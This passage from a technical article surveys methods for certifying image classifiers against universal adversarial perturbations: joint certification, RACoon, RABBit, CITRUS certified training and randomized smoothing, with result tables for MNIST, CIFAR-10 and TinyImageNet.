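| MNIST, Conv-big, PGD | 16 | 69.7% | 70.7% |
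| MNIST, Conv-big, PGD | 32 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B, PGD | 3 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B, PGD | 1 | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B, PGD | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Joint certification raised certified accuracy by up to 13 points, but it can't compensate for bounds that are already too loose. Zeng and colleagues think looser bounds may explain why Conv-big, the largest MNIST network, had the worst certificates. Three universal attacks on the PGD-trained MNIST networks left accuracy above the certified value in every case, as they must if the certificates are correct.

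### From a batch to new images

A certificate for 100 images says nothing directly about the next image. Zeng and colleagues extend it by treating the batch as a random sample. With probability at least 1 − ξ, accuracy on the whole distribution of images, under any perturbation within the budget, is at least:

certified accuracy on the batch − t

where t is the solution of

(1 + 4t) · ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) · ln(1/ξ)

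For 90% confidence (ξ = 0.1), t is about 11.5 percentage points with 100 images and 3.5 with 1,000. In one example using 1,000 MNIST images, the guarantee for the ordinary Conv-4-layer network was 84.73% at a budget of 6.

The sample has to be representative for only one perturbation, the pattern that does the most damage on the whole distribution. That pattern doesn't depend on which images end up in the sample, so its certified accuracy on the sample is unlikely to exceed its true value by more than t. The optimization finds the lowest certified accuracy on the sample for any pattern, which can't be higher than the value for this one. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same source as the sample, so a certificate based on daytime photographs wouldn't cover photographs taken at night.

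A verifier can also certify a whole test set by dividing it into small groups and averaging their certified accuracies. The average is a lower bound on the test set's accuracy under a universal perturbation, for the same reason that the group risks in shared adversarial training are upper bounds on the universal risk. Smaller groups are quicker to certify but give a looser bound.

### Choosing the bounds jointly

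Zeng and colleagues compute each image's linear bounds separately. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, choose the bounds together. Their verifier, RACoon, chooses α in the lower line α · z to make a joint proof easier. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

To show that no single pattern fools every image in a small set, RACoon gives the images weights λᵢ that add up to 1. Considering one wrong label per image, it then looks for weights and slopes that make this quantity as large as possible:

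G = Σ λᵢ · bᵢ − ε · ‖ Σ λᵢ · aᵢ ‖₁

G is the lowest value that the weighted average of the bounds can take. If G is positive, then under every allowed perturbation at least one margin must be positive. In the two-image example, equal weights make the slopes +1 and −1 cancel, and G is 0.5.

The search uses gradient steps, like an attack, but a weak search only makes the certificate lower than necessary. The certificate remains valid.

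The number of cases grows quickly, since four images with nine wrong labels each give 6,561 combinations. RACoon therefore sets aside the images it can certify individually, refines the bounds for a few promising sets, and passes the results to a mixed-integer program like the one above.

Banerjee and Singh compared the methods on batches of 20 MNIST images or ten CIFAR-10 images, averaging over ten batches. The networks in the table were trained in ways that make certification easier.

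| Dataset and network | Budget | Separately | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IBPMedium | 51 | 80.5% | 82.0% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, IBPMedium | 3 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, IBPSmall | 6 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall (DiffAI) | 8 | 16.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |

A later comparison shows that the gains over separate certification are partly due to a weak baseline. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) included stronger separate verifiers that use branch and bound, which splits a problem into two cases at a chosen ReLU, one for negative inputs and one for positive. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer adds any slack.

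On all nine networks, the best separate verifier beat both earlier joint methods. RABBit, which combines splitting with joint bounds, beat all of them, but only by 0.6 to 4.8 points. For a CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 5, the best separate verifier certified 55.0%, RACoon 51.6% and RABBit 59.8%. Loose bounds on each image therefore seem to have caused more of the pessimism than ignoring the shared pattern did. The percentages here cover only images that the network classifies correctly when clean, so they aren't comparable with those in the tables above.

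RABBit seems to be the strongest published verifier for universal perturbations, and later work has addressed other problems. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) verifies several images together to save time, but allows a different perturbation for each image. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split the problem by the difference between a neuron's values on two inputs, instead of by its value on one input. They argue that RABBit misses this opportunity. But they tested the idea on a different property, whether similar inputs always produce similar outputs, so it is unknown whether it helps with universal perturbations.

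### Training a network for certification

Whether robustness can be proved depends more on the network than on the verifier. Certified training includes the bounds in the training loss, so the network learns weights that make those bounds tight.

The usual starting point is interval bound propagation, which computes a lowest and a highest value for every neuron. It is fast but ignores how neurons depend on each other. If z lies between 0 and 1, for example, it bounds z − z between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. The training loss compares the lowest score of the correct label with the highest scores of the wrong ones:

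loss = ln( 1 + Σ exp( highest score of wrong label j − lowest score of correct label ) )

When the box covers the whole perturbation budget, these bounds are so loose that training with them considerably lowers clean accuracy. The SABR method instead uses PGD to find a separate perturbation for each image and computes the bounds only for a small box around it.

*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* adapts SABR in a method called CITRUS. In a batch with a dog, a cat and a ship, CITRUS computes a perturbation for each image. It then trains the network to classify the dog correctly in small boxes around the cat's and the ship's perturbations, but not around the dog's own. In general, the loss for image i is:

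Σ over j ≠ i of box loss( xᵢ + vⱼ, radius τ )

where vⱼ is the perturbation computed for image j.

The reasoning is that a useful universal perturbation must fool at least two images, so one that fools the dog must also fool some other image. Finding the patterns that fool both images would be too slow, so CITRUS considers all patterns that fool any of the others. Up to this point, the loss is an upper bound on the damage, assuming that the worst universal pattern fools at least two images. The guarantee is lost in the last step, because a small box around one PGD perturbation may not contain every pattern that fools the image. The certificate therefore has to come from a verifier after training.

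The table compares CITRUS with the earlier method that had the highest certified accuracy in each case. The verifier certified the test images in groups of five.

| Dataset | Budget | Earlier method, clean / certified | CITRUS, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5 | 98.8% / 95.4% | 99.0% / 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 79.8% / 66.6% | 83.5% / 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 52.4% / 41.6% | 63.1% / 39.9% |
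| TinyImageNet | 1 | 29.0% / 24.7% | 35.6% / 26.3% |

CITRUS mainly improves clean accuracy, which rose by almost 11 points on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, while certified accuracy fell by less than two points. The gain comes from leaving out each image's own perturbation. When CITRUS included it, clean accuracy fell from 63.1% to 50.2%, and certified accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Training took about 20 hours, compared with four for SABR.

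The guarantee still comes with much lower accuracy. CITRUS can't exceed 63.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even if no attack succeeds, while universal adversarial training keeps around 90% under the attacks researchers have tried. A defender has to choose between that higher accuracy without a useful proof and a proof that covers 40% of images.

### How far this is from ImageNet

For each dataset, the next table gives the highest certified accuracy at the largest budget with a useful result. The networks are the ones from the certified-training comparison.

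| Dataset | Pixel values per image | Budget | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 76.5 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8 | 41.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 1 | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | about 150,000 | 10 | none |

The CIFAR-10 budget is close to the usual ImageNet budget of 10, but CIFAR-10 has much smaller images and only ten categories. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, the certified budget is a tenth of the ImageNet one. Most networks in the table have about seven layers, while the ImageNet defenses described earlier protect networks with up to 152. Zeng and colleagues, Banerjee and Singh, and Suresh and colleagues all say that their methods don't yet scale to ImageNet.

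Randomized smoothing can handle larger networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. This makes classification slower, but it gives the smoothed classifier a guarantee that holds with high probability. The standard guarantee covers only perturbations up to a certain ℓ2 norm. Changing every pixel value of an ImageNet photograph by 10 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 3,900, far more than such guarantees usually cover.
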